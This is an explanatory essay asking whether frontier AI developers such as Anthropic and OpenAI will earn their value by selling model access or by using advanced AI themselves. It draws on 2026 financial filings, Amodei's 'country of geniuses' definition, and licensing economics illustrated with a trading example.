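# Do AI companies earn their value by selling services or by using general AI themselves?

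## What AI developers sell and what they spend

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind. Their income comes mainly from access sales, where people and businesses pay to give a model questions and tasks. A developer could also profit from own use, which means putting a model to work for itself on, say, a new medicine or a trading strategy, and earning from the result. How much of these companies' value rests on each is unsettled. The question matters because they have committed to far more computing capacity, or compute, than present sales could pay for, so somebody must expect much larger income later.

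Anthropic provides the clearest view of the business because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. It filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaked accounts and from reporters' conversations with people close to its investor briefings.

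### Tokens, subscriptions and seats

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers whose software sends text to Claude and who pay by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists the autumn 2026 prices in its profile *Anthropic*. Opus 5.5, a model for complex professional work, cost $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Fable 5.1, meant for long and demanding projects, cost $10 and $50. At the Opus rates, reading 200,000 tokens of a company's code and writing 20,000 tokens of changes costs $1.20.

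A single call to the model costs little, but an AI agent (a model that works through a task in steps and operates other software) may call the model many times before it finishes. Revenue can therefore rise steeply even if the number of customers stays the same, as long as usage grows enough to more than offset price cuts. Anthropic estimated that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

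An individual subscription to Claude Pro costs $20 a month, and the Max plans cost $100 or $200, each with a usage allowance. Businesses on the team plans buy a seat for each employee at $20 to $125 a month. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan combines seats with metered use. The seat fee covers only access, and the customer also pays for tokens at the ordinary rates.

According to Sacra's account of the filing, Anthropic took in $26.3 billion from metered use in the first nine months of 2026, or 79 percent of revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. These two lines make up all of its revenue, and there is no separate line for anything Anthropic made with Claude and sold on its own account. About 11,900 customers, who each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, supplied 74 percent of revenue in that period, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

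OpenAI started with consumers. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August its advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now account for most of its revenue.

When sales grow this fast, last year's revenue is a poor guide to the present, so companies often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Its actual revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.95 billion in the third quarter. A run rate matches a year's revenue only if the recent pace holds, and Anthropic's has not been steady. Its revenue grew about 144 percent from the first quarter to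 the second, then about 47 percent from the second to the third.

### Where the money goes

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and practice problems through it and keeps adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. Before a large training run, researchers test their ideas in many smaller ones. All of this takes chips, and so does serving the finished model, because every customer request requires more computation. Developers also pay for staff (Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September), sales and overheads.

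Compute is by far the largest expense. It cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than half of the $34.5 billion in total expenses that MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports for the period. Research and development took most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of the year, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Serving customers is estimated to have taken less than a third of that spending.

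That puts the compute for serving customers at under $3 billion, against $16.3 billion of revenue. On these figures, selling access to Claude covers its own computing cost several times over, and Anthropic runs close to break-even because it spends the surplus on research and the next model. But serving customers involves costs other than compute, and Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute does not establish a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the product. Anthropic also could not stop training and keep the surplus as profit, because many companies use both its models and OpenAI's and move work between them as each new release changes which is better. Part of the research spending is therefore a cost of keeping current customers rather than a long-term investment.

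AI developers can shift computing capacity between research and sales as demand changes. Training models and serving customers both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and chips that can do one can generally do the other. This flexibility has limits, because the largest training runs need thousands of chips with fast connections between them, whereas customer requests can go to scattered sites. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic has built to assign its workloads across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The prospectus it quotes presents compute as a single need on which the company's ability to "develop, train, improve, and deploy" models depends. When capacity is short, Anthropic cannot sell the chip time that its own researchers use.

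### Who owns the data centers

Anthropic owns very little of this equipment. It rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 it has also made deals with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns large numbers of Nvidia chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, and they also compete with it and buy its models. Partly to depend on them less, Anthropic has begun a program of dedicated sites called Anthropic Direct. Its partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the capacity. In some cases it will also buy the chips. Chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of a data center's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

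Capital spending is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Because Anthropic rents computing power, its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, about a twentieth of its compute bill. The cloud companies buy the chips and recover the cost through rent, so almost all the capital spending on the build-out appears in their accounts rather than Anthropic's.

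A compute commitment is a contract to pay for capacity over future years, often whether or not the customer uses it. Anthropic's commitments stood at about $895.4 billion in the November filing. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, notes that other companies carry this capacity on their balance sheets and can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay.

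### Profit, cash and the $80.7 billion loss

Operating profit is revenue minus the cost of running the business, including research, before interest, taxes and changes in the value of debts and investments. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, its only profitable quarter out of seven. In the third quarter it lost $567 million, mainly because it bought expensive short-term compute. It also publishes an adjusted figure that excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. By that measure, its profit was 15 percent of revenue in the third quarter. This adjustment is common among technology companies, but it makes the result look better than it is, because paying employees in shares dilutes other shareholders.

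Free cash flow is the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment. Anthropic's operations generated $3.93 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, leaving free cash flow of about $3.45 billion after capital spending, by Tully's calculation. The company had an operating loss of $693 million over the same period. Free cash flow can be positive despite an operating loss because some expenses, such as pay in shares, use no cash.

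For those same six months, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion. This is one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares.

A rising share price can cause a company to report a large loss without spending any cash. For example, an investor might lend a company $1 billion with the right to be repaid in a fixed number of shares, worth $1 billion at the time. If the share price then rises fourfold, the investor has a claim on $4 billion of stock. If the company carries the note at its current value, it must raise the debt on its books from $1 billion to $4 billion and record the $3 billion difference as a loss. Something similar happened at Anthropic, which investors valued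 at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May.

Lenders record gains where Anthropic records charges. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites Amazon, which recorded a $12.3 billion increase in a single quarter, primarily from its Anthropic stock. The charge reflects a real loss for Anthropic's other shareholders, because the noteholders get a larger share of the company than their money would buy today, but it is not evidence of whether Claude earns more than it costs to run. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the notes have in effect already become shares. The third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion still included a further $21.9 billion of such charges, on notes and other financing instruments. The notes do not explain $8.3 billion of the first-half loss. The operating loss accounts for less than a tenth of that amount, and the rest also arose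 outside operations.

### OpenAI's figures beside Anthropic's

OpenAI is losing money. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports figures the company gave investors on November 10, 2026. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up almost 50 percent from the second, while the adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

| 2026, billions of dollars | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
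|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating result | about +2.2 | about +2.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| As a share of revenue | +19% | +15% | −150% | −109% |

OpenAI's adjusted figure also leaves out pay in shares, which came to another $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial site that cites the Wall Street Journal. With share pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion on $10 billion of sales.

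The revenue row overstates the gap between the companies, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. However, counting partner sales differently would not turn the $10.9 billion loss in the table into a profit.

OpenAI's losses are large but shrinking relative to its revenue. It lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. It told investors that its run rate at the end of September was roughly $50 billion, but that figure also deserves some suspicion. Landymore reports that it was $20 billion below what OpenAI had told investors a month earlier.

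The leaked audited accounts show that OpenAI took in $13.07 billion over the whole of 2025 and spent about $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier and one of its investors. The net loss was $60.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors attribute the roughly $40 billion gap between the operating and net losses to the same kind of revaluation that increased Anthropic's net loss.

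OpenAI needs future income to cover what it already spends, while Anthropic needs it to pay for what it has promised to buy. Anthropic roughly covers its present costs. By Mowshowitz's count, it had raised $141 billion by late October and still had $131 billion on hand, so it has spent little of its investors' money. At the end of September, its customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, which would not cover one more quarter like the last. The rest of the money for its purchases has to come from customers who pay as they go and can switch to a rival, or from a source of income that does not yet appear in the accounts.

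## The "country of geniuses in a data center" and the thesis built on it

In May 2019, at a venture-capital event in San Francisco, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company planned to make money. Altman said that OpenAI had never had any revenue and had no plans for any. It had made its investors a soft promise that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask that system to find a way to earn them a return. The audience laughed. Altman acknowledged that it sounded like a television comedy but said he believed it.

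The promise left open how to make money. A generally intelligent system might recommend trading shares, inventing drugs, or charging people $20 a month to talk to it. OpenAI began charging that fee in 2023 without such a recommendation.

OpenAI gave a similar warning to investors in its for-profit arm. It told them that they could lose their capital and would be wise to see the investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it would be hard to know what role money would play after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or beats people at most kinds of work). NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* presented this as a warning that AGI may make money obsolete, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. The practical terms of the notice mattered more. OpenAI's mission came before any duty to make a profit, the company could reinvest all of its cash, and it capped what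 early investors could earn. Under these terms, even if the system found a way to make a fortune, much of it might never reach investors.

### What Amodei meant by the phrase

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supplied the picture of advanced AI that most people in the industry now have in mind. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, about the good that AI could do in medicine, economic development and other fields, he listed the properties of what he called "powerful AI" and summed them up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He repeated the six-part definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on AI's risks.

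Amodei describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch. Mathematics has come furthest. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems, and in November work with AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. Programming is not far behind, since the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Biology is at an earlier stage. Anthropic's prospectus describes discoveries made directly with Claude. Its example, quoted in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026), is a molecular machine that "might have the potential"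 to become a biotechnology tool, perhaps for editing genes. This is a promising lead, but it is less than a Nobel laureate in biology would have achieved.

The model can also use all the tools available to a remote worker: text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people, and it does all of this better than the most capable humans. Current agents have most of these tools. Outperforming the most capable humans is much harder, because the model has to beat the best person in every kind of remote work.

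The AI can work on its own on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, as a smart employee would, asking questions when it needs to. Models in late 2026 can do tasks that take hours, and often ones that take days, at least in software, where a program can test whether the result works.

The model has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. This is the least demanding part of the definition, but it most limits what a developer could earn, because a model can control a laboratory only if the laboratory's owner gives it access.

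The chips that trained the model can run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at that speed would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people. In the second essay, Amodei asks readers to picture 50 million. Developers already run very large numbers of conversations at once, and each model reads and writes faster than any person, so the main remaining requirements are more capable copies and enough chips. Amodei expected large enough clusters by about 2027. He allows that the copies may have to wait for physical processes, such as the growth of a cell culture.

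Finally, the copies can work independently on unrelated tasks or together as people do, with some groups trained for particular jobs. Developers now run agents in large teams, but it is unclear whether a million of them could manage a project as well as a good organization of people, because coordination gets harder as a team grows.

*Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short commentary in an online AGI journal on the essay of the same name, compared the definition with the state of AI no later than May 2026. It counted high speed as achieved in some fields and the use of digital tools as well under way. It described ability beyond top humans in most fields, long autonomous work and coordination among many copies as still "significant obstacles". Results since then have weakened that assessment, most clearly in mathematics.

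The commentary's other complaint, that Amodei's list omits robust generalization (the ability to cope with situations unlike those in training), holds up better. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) make a related distinction between closed worlds, where the task is well specified, and open ones, where goals conflict and information is missing. A proof can be checked for validity and software can be tested, but deciding which drug to develop or which company to buy gives much slower and noisier feedback. A developer that wanted to profit from its own geniuses would have to make many such decisions.

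### What the definitions leave out

Amodei's definition describes what the system can do and how many copies could run, but does not mention income. The definition would apply equally whether the owner rented out the country of geniuses by the hour, kept it for itself or gave it away.

Fletcher and Khan collect several other definitions that refer to the economy more directly, but these do not settle the matter either. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google's version is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, prefers an "economic Turing test", which an AI agent passes if an employer decides to hire it after it has done a job, and only then learns that it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted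 by pay. The AI in this test works for somebody else, so the definition closest to Anthropic's own business assumes that a customer pays for the AI's work.

Microsoft and OpenAI went furthest: according to leaked documents, OpenAI's technology had to generate $100 billion in profit before the company could declare that it had reached AGI. Fletcher and Khan object that this threshold doesn't specify how the profit must arise, so a large enough subscription business would meet it without any Nobel-level intelligence. They add that such a threshold gives companies a reason to postpone the announcement or keep the definition vague, because contracts depend on whether AGI has been reached. Elon Musk had the opposite incentive when he argued in a lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4, a model from 2023, already qualified as AGI. Announcements that AGI has or has not arrived are therefore weak evidence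 about when a developer could earn money from it.

### Two distinctions

Discussions of what AI developers are worth tend to merge the question of when the income arrives with the separate question of whether it comes from selling access to models or from the developers using the models themselves.

| | Present income | Future income |
|---|---|---|
| Selling access | Subscriptions, seats and metered use of Claude or ChatGPT | Renting out a country of geniuses, whether one copy at a time or a million |
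| Own use | A trading firm that runs its forecasting models on its own account | A developer that sets its geniuses to work on medicines, software or investments and earns from the results |

Developers could recover their spending on compute by selling the services of future AI, which is the top right box of the table. A common argument leaves this out when it concludes that developers must intend to use the AI themselves because present sales cannot pay for the compute they have ordered. Suppose that a developer could run a million copies of a future system, and that customers would pay $100,000 for a year of one skilled person's work. If each copy did the work of one person, renting them all out would bring in $100 billion a year. If each worked ten times as fast as a person and the price of a person's work held, the figure would be $1 trillion. The price would probably fall with so much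 new labor for hire, and rivals would push it down further. But the developer in this example still earns an enormous return without using the AI itself. Buying compute in the expectation of such a system is therefore a bet on future capability, and the return could come from either sales or the developer's own use.

The rows differ in what the customer pays for. If a drug company pays Anthropic by the token and finds a medicine with Claude's help, Anthropic has sold access. If Anthropic finds the medicine itself and licenses it to the drug company, that counts as own use, even though both cases involve the same companies and model.

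Three unusual companies show how the categories work. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded with two colleagues in June 2024, set out to build a safe superintelligence and to sell nothing until then. In April 2025 it raised $2 billion at a reported valuation of $32 billion. It had no product, so all of that value lay in the future. Its founders have never committed to keeping a superintelligence solely for the company's own use. When asked in a November 2025 podcast interview how the company would make money, Sutskever answered much as Altman had in 2019. He said the company was concentrating on research and the answer would reveal itself. Safe Superintelligence therefore belongs in the right-hand column, but its row is undecided.

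Macrohard is closer to the strong idea of own use. Musk announced the project in August 2025 as an AI software company inside xAI, his AI developer. The name is a play on Microsoft. Musk reasoned that because software companies make no physical goods, AI agents should be able to simulate one entirely. If the agents wrote and sold a rival to Microsoft's office programs, that would be own use, because customers would pay for the program without using the model themselves. In March 2026 Musk described Macrohard as a joint project of xAI and Tesla that could in principle emulate whole companies. That ambition is compatible with either own use or selling services. If xAI and Tesla offer the emulation to other businesses as a service, Macrohard will move to the top row, because customers will be renting AI workers from it much as they do from Anthropic.

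The trading firm is the only one of the three with a proven income. XTX Markets in London forecasts prices with machine-learning models, which it runs on tens of thousands of its own chips. It makes its money by trading on the forecasts, not by selling access to them. XTX shows that a company can prosper today by using AI itself, but its models do one narrow job, and a price forecast loses its value when others have it too. A general system that writes software or answers medical questions stays just as useful when many customers have it, so XTX's example may not apply to Anthropic.

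### The strong thesis and the weak one

The thesis that AI developers will earn their value by using their own AI has a strong and a weak version. The strong thesis is that most of the value will come from this use, and that selling access funds the company until then. The weak thesis is that a developer's use of its own AI adds to sales or protects them. For example, a developer might use its best model to build the next one sooner, and so keep customers who would otherwise leave. The weak thesis could be true even if all revenue still came from customers who pay for access.

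Anthropic's prospectus is the most careful statement any developer has made about its business, because the company is legally liable for what it tells investors there. Reporters who read the filing found that Anthropic expects AI to be enormous and expects to sell it. A draft that leaked in September already contained the first expectation. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026) described the draft as a bet that AI will transform the economy more than industrialization, electricity and the internet did. That bet concerns the size of the change and doesn't specify where Anthropic's own income will come from.

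The commercial parts of the filing are more specific. *Anthropic's S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent over $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026 and that the company warns investors it has little experience of building and managing a direct sales force. Garfinkle takes this as a reminder that AI is still a product that somebody has to sell. According to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026), nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year, and 250 of them pay at least $10 million. Half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, and in the third quarter these payments were less than 0.1 percent of those customers' total expenses. Optimists read that small percentage as room to grow. Fried describes buying the shares as a bet that customers' spending will keep pace with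 the cost of computing, which puts the bet in the top right box of the table.

The revenue supports the same conclusion. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes CNBC's total of $33.24 billion for the nine months to September 2026, and all of it came from access sales. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's industry code as 7372, the US government's code for prepackaged software. The code is weak evidence, but the cover lists no code for drug development or asset management.

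The prospectus contains two signs of Anthropic using its own AI. One is the biological research that Turner quotes, where Anthropic reports a discovery but no income. The other is the use of Claude to build its successors. Mowshowitz reads this "closing the loop" as the core of the business plan, and on his reading Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this effort fails. This use is very ambitious, but it fits the weak thesis well because its commercial purpose is to have a better model than competitors, which customers will pay for.

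Gruber (2026), a critic of Anthropic, offers a more radical reading in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*. He argues that the share sale makes sense only to someone who thinks Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence, a belief he compares to a religious one. Part of his case is that Anthropic sells compute at a loss, which he based on reports of the September draft and its figures for 2025. The 2026 accounts do not support this, since revenue in the first half of the year was several times the estimated cost of the compute that served customers. His stronger argument is that a company with good competitors, customers free to leave and half a trillion dollars of bills to pay needs an extraordinary future to justify its price. But the winner of such a race could still make its money by selling services. Gruber's argument, if it is right, therefore shows that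 buyers of the shares need the right-hand column, but it does not settle which row.

Company statements thus support the weak thesis. It is harder to judge how much they count against the strong one, because Anthropic would have reasons not to disclose a plan to earn money by using its own AI. It could not credibly estimate the plan's value, and regulators and courts treat unsupported forecasts harshly. Customers would also dislike the plan, and a bank or a drug company might hesitate to send its work to a supplier that intended to compete with it. Altman could speak freely in 2019 partly because OpenAI had no customers to lose. The lack of such statements is still evidence about 2026 and 2027, since a company about to earn large sums this way would have to tell investors, but it is much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

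### Five premises

To get from a country of geniuses to a good investment in a developer that uses it in-house, five things have to be true:

1. Such systems arrive within the investment horizon, which here means while the developer can still use the compute and money it is now committing.
2. Using them earns more than selling access to them.
3. The developer keeps the gains, and does not lose most of them to customers, suppliers, rivals or governments.
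4. The developer can finance the wait.
5. Shareholders who buy at today's price get a good return.

The strong thesis is about where the value comes from, and it depends on the first three premises. Someone who expects developers to grow rich by renting out their geniuses can do without the premise that using the AI themselves earns more, but needs the other four to recommend the shares. The last premise is separate because shareholders can do badly even when a company succeeds, if the price they paid for their shares already assumed that success. Anthropic's shareholders face a further complication because it is a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh their financial interests against its purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake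 will choose a majority of the board. If a country of geniuses did produce a fortune, the founders and the trust would have a large say in how much of it the other shareholders received.

An argument that needs five premises to hold is weaker than it feels. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of holding, assuming the ones before it do, the chance that all five hold is about 33 percent.

### Will such systems arrive in time?

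Amodei bases his case for an early arrival on a long trend. He and his co-founders were among the first to document scaling laws, the finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers add compute and training tasks. In his January 2026 essay, he writes that three years earlier AI struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely produce a line of code. When he wrote the essay, some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all of their coding to it. If the trend continues, he argues, AI will overtake people at nearly every kind of task within a few years. He also thinks the trend may understate the pace because AI now helps to build AI, and he estimated that one generation was perhaps one or two years from being able to build the next without people.

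Fortune (2026) reported the shortest figure in Amodei's forecast, that powerful AI might appear within one to two years. The essay gives this "a decent chance", gives a very strong chance for the next few years, and allows that the wait could be considerably longer. Amodei also notes there that both of his essays gave one to two years as the shortest likely wait. They were written fifteen months apart, so the earliest date moved back by about fifteen months. This does not refute him, since the shortest likely wait is not a prediction of when powerful AI will arrive, but it is a reason to be careful with the near end of the range. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. That is a good record for a scientist, but an error of that size is serious for a company with monthly payments to make.

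Amodei is also raising money on this forecast. The best check on it is the work that models have done since he made it, which on the whole supports him. Models that were beginning to make progress on open problems in January were settling famous ones by November. Anyone who read the definition in 2024 and dismissed the line about unsolved theorems as fantasy would have to reconsider the rest of the list. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, citing Claude's ability to code at the level of the company's top engineers.

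The weak point is the word "most" in "most relevant fields". The clearest successes are in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer and a model can practice millions of times during training. Amodei reports similar rates of improvement in biology, finance and physics, but a model can improve rapidly in a field and still be some way from exceeding its best people. Developers already earn a great deal by selling software by the token, but the proof of a great theorem would earn them almost nothing. For the strong thesis to hold, much of the income would have to come from medicine, investment or running businesses, where the evidence of superhuman work is weakest.

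How long a delay in powerful AI a company could survive depends on its compute contracts. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of up to $3.1 billion a month. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 or 2028, at the early end of Amodei's range, Anthropic would have between one and three years of that capacity left. If it arrived in 2031, Anthropic would have used all of that capacity for lesser models and would have had to cover the cost with revenue from them. Fried reports, however, that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Three months at the top rate come to $9.3 billion, which Anthropic could survive paying. Many of its other compute commitments include minimum payments, so a delay would cost far more under those contracts.

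The first premise is plausible but unproven. In mathematics and programming, a system close to Amodei's description already exists or is very near. Given the pace of progress in 2026, it is reasonable to expect a system that meets the description in most fields by the end of the decade, though a model could meet it and still be brilliant at proofs but mediocre at running a company. Customers will pay more for access in each field where a model overtakes the experts, so even partial progress toward the country of geniuses raises a developer's income from selling access, along with whatever it could earn by keeping the model to itself.

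## When an owner gains more by using an AI system than by selling it

The strong thesis requires that a developer earn more by using its AI than by selling access to it. With most goods, the owner has to choose between using and selling, since a farmer who eats an apple can no longer sell it. But a trained model is a file of numbers that its developer can copy at almost no cost, so the developer can use a model to work on a new medicine and rent out the same model at the same time. Developers would naturally do both, so anyone who expects them to stop selling has to explain what they would lose by selling.

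### What a sale costs the developer

Copying a model is free, but the chips that run it cost money. Each customer's request takes chip time that the developer could have used itself. Serving that request costs the developer only the chips' rent when chips are plentiful, but when they are scarce, it costs whatever the best in-house project would have earned with them.

According to Anthropic's accounts, each dollar it spent on compute for customers in the first half of 2026 brought in more than $5 of sales, which gives an idea of how much an in-house project would have to return. The next customer may pay less than the average one, but an in-house project also has to make up for delay. A medicine that returned $5 per dollar of compute ten years from now would be worth only about $1.24 today to an investor who wants 15 percent a year. Other in-house projects might earn more than sales even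 when compute is scarce. A trading program might earn millions from a few minutes of computing, and no customer who pays by the token would outbid it.

Selling access can also reduce what the developer earns from using the AI itself. Customers may exploit the same opportunity, which leaves less for everyone. They may become stronger competitors in a business that the developer runs. A rival may also buy access for distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so acquire much of the stronger model's ability. If none of this happens, the developer gives up only the chip time used to serve the customer. For example, selling an AI system to hairdressers would not reduce what a developer earned from using the same system to run a copper mine.

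Economists have studied the same trade-off in patents. Arora and Fosfuri (1999), in *Licensing the Market for Technology*, call the payments that a patent holder collects from a licensee the revenue effect, and the profit it loses to the new competitor the rent dissipation effect. Licensing is profitable when the revenue effect is larger. In their model, research laboratories license more than large, established producers, other things being equal, because they have less to lose from new competition. A frontier AI developer in 2026 is in nearly the same position as a laboratory, because it has hardly any drug sales or trading profits for its customers to erode.

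Keeping a model off the market therefore makes sense only under fairly restrictive conditions. Selling access must destroy much of the value of the advantage the model gives, or chips must be so scarce that serving customers displaces a more valuable use. The developer must be unable to recover that loss through the price it charges. It must also own, or be able to buy, whatever else the business needs, and no rival can be selling a model that does the job about as well.

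### A trading advantage shared among several users

Trading in financial markets comes closest to meeting these conditions, and it is the main example in *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay argues that AI developers will find it hard to profit in the usual ways. They cannot cut research without falling behind, and they cannot raise prices much because customers switch easily and open-source competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months, partly by distillation. It concludes that developers will start to keep their models in-house and build new companies inside their own. Trading firms are a natural choice because many AI researchers used to work at them. The essay puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year, with some firms making as much as $50 billion.

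The main argument is that a trading advantage is worth less in total when more firms have it. Suppose a model detects that a company's shares are $2 too cheap, and every 100 million shares bought push the price up by $1. The profit on each share is the gap between price and value that remains after everyone has bought. A single user earns the most by buying 100 million shares, which leaves a gap of $1 and a profit of $100 million. Buying 120 million would leave a gap of 80 cents and a profit of $96 million.

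Now suppose a second trader gets the same model. In Cournot competition, each rival chooses how much to trade, taking the others' amounts as given. Each trader buys about 67 million shares, the gap shrinks to 67 cents, and together they make $89 million. They buy more than would maximize their combined profit because each ignores how its purchases reduce the other's profit.

| Users of the same advantage | Shares bought, millions | Gap left per share | Joint profit, $ millions | Profit of each, $ millions |
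|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 133 | $0.67 | 89 | 44 |
| 5 | 167 | $0.33 | 56 | 11 |
| 10 | 182 | $0.18 | 33 | 3 |

The same steps give the general formula. If the initial gap is *a* and each share bought narrows it by *b*, then each of *n* equal traders buys *a*/(*b*(*n* + 1)) shares. The remaining gap is *a*/(*n* + 1), and joint profit is *na*²/(*b*(*n* + 1)²). A sole user makes *a*²/(4*b*), so joint profit is 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² times the sole user's profit. If the sole user makes $100 million, the traders together make 100 × 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² million dollars.

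The forum essay makes the stronger claim that total profit is inversely proportional to the number of firms. That would leave $50 million for two users and $20 million for five, which is too low if traders behave as Cournot's model assumes. The claim is about right for large numbers, since going from 10 users to 20 nearly halves the total, from $33 million to $18 million. If the traders bid against each other on price for the same shares, even one extra user could wipe out nearly all the profit.

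So a developer that sold this advantage to five traders could collect at most $56 million, even if it took every dollar they made. If it kept the advantage and traded for itself, it would make $100 million. According to the essay, it also wouldn't have to leave a share of the gain with a customer.

### Charging for each use

The loss in this example comes from traders buying too much, which the developer can discourage with a royalty on each share they buy. Suppose it licenses five traders and charges 80 cents a share. The royalty reduces the $2 gap to $1.20 for each trader, and the five together buy 100 million shares, the same number a sole user would have bought. The joint profit returns to $100 million. The developer gets $80 million in royalties and could collect much of the other $20 million through a flat fee. Selling then earns the developer about as much as using the system itself,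 and more if the traders bring any skill of their own.

Research on patent licensing supports royalties, with some qualifications. *Fee versus royalty licensing in a Cournot duopoly model* (Wang, 1998) found that a patent holder that competes with its licensee can do better with a royalty than with a fixed fee, because the royalty leaves it with a cost advantage. For an inventor outside the industry, *Fees versus royalties and the private value of a patent* (Kamien and Tauman, 1986) favored the fixed fee. *Patent licensing in a Cournot oligopoly* (Sen and Tauman, 2018) found that royalties are generally better for the inventor once the industry is large. In that model, an inventor that charges royalties does best by licensing every firm, while one that charges fixed fees usually limits the number of licensees.

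Sen and Tauman also find that a royalty adds nothing when an invention is "drastic", meaning that its owner could charge a monopolist's price and still undercut everyone who uses the old method. A company already in the industry that owns such an invention can take the whole market by refusing to license it. An AI system would be drastic if it were so much better than the alternatives that its developer's own drug or software company could drive out all its competitors.

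AI developers now charge by the token, rather than collecting a royalty on each share as in the trading example, so a customer pays the same to find a mispriced stock whether it then buys a thousand shares or 50 million. To charge by the share, the developer would have to see its customers' trades and prove which ones came from its model. A trading firm could easily claim that its own analysts had found the opportunity. Using its own model is therefore most attractive to a developer when an answer is worth more if fewer people have it and the developer cannot see what customers do with it.

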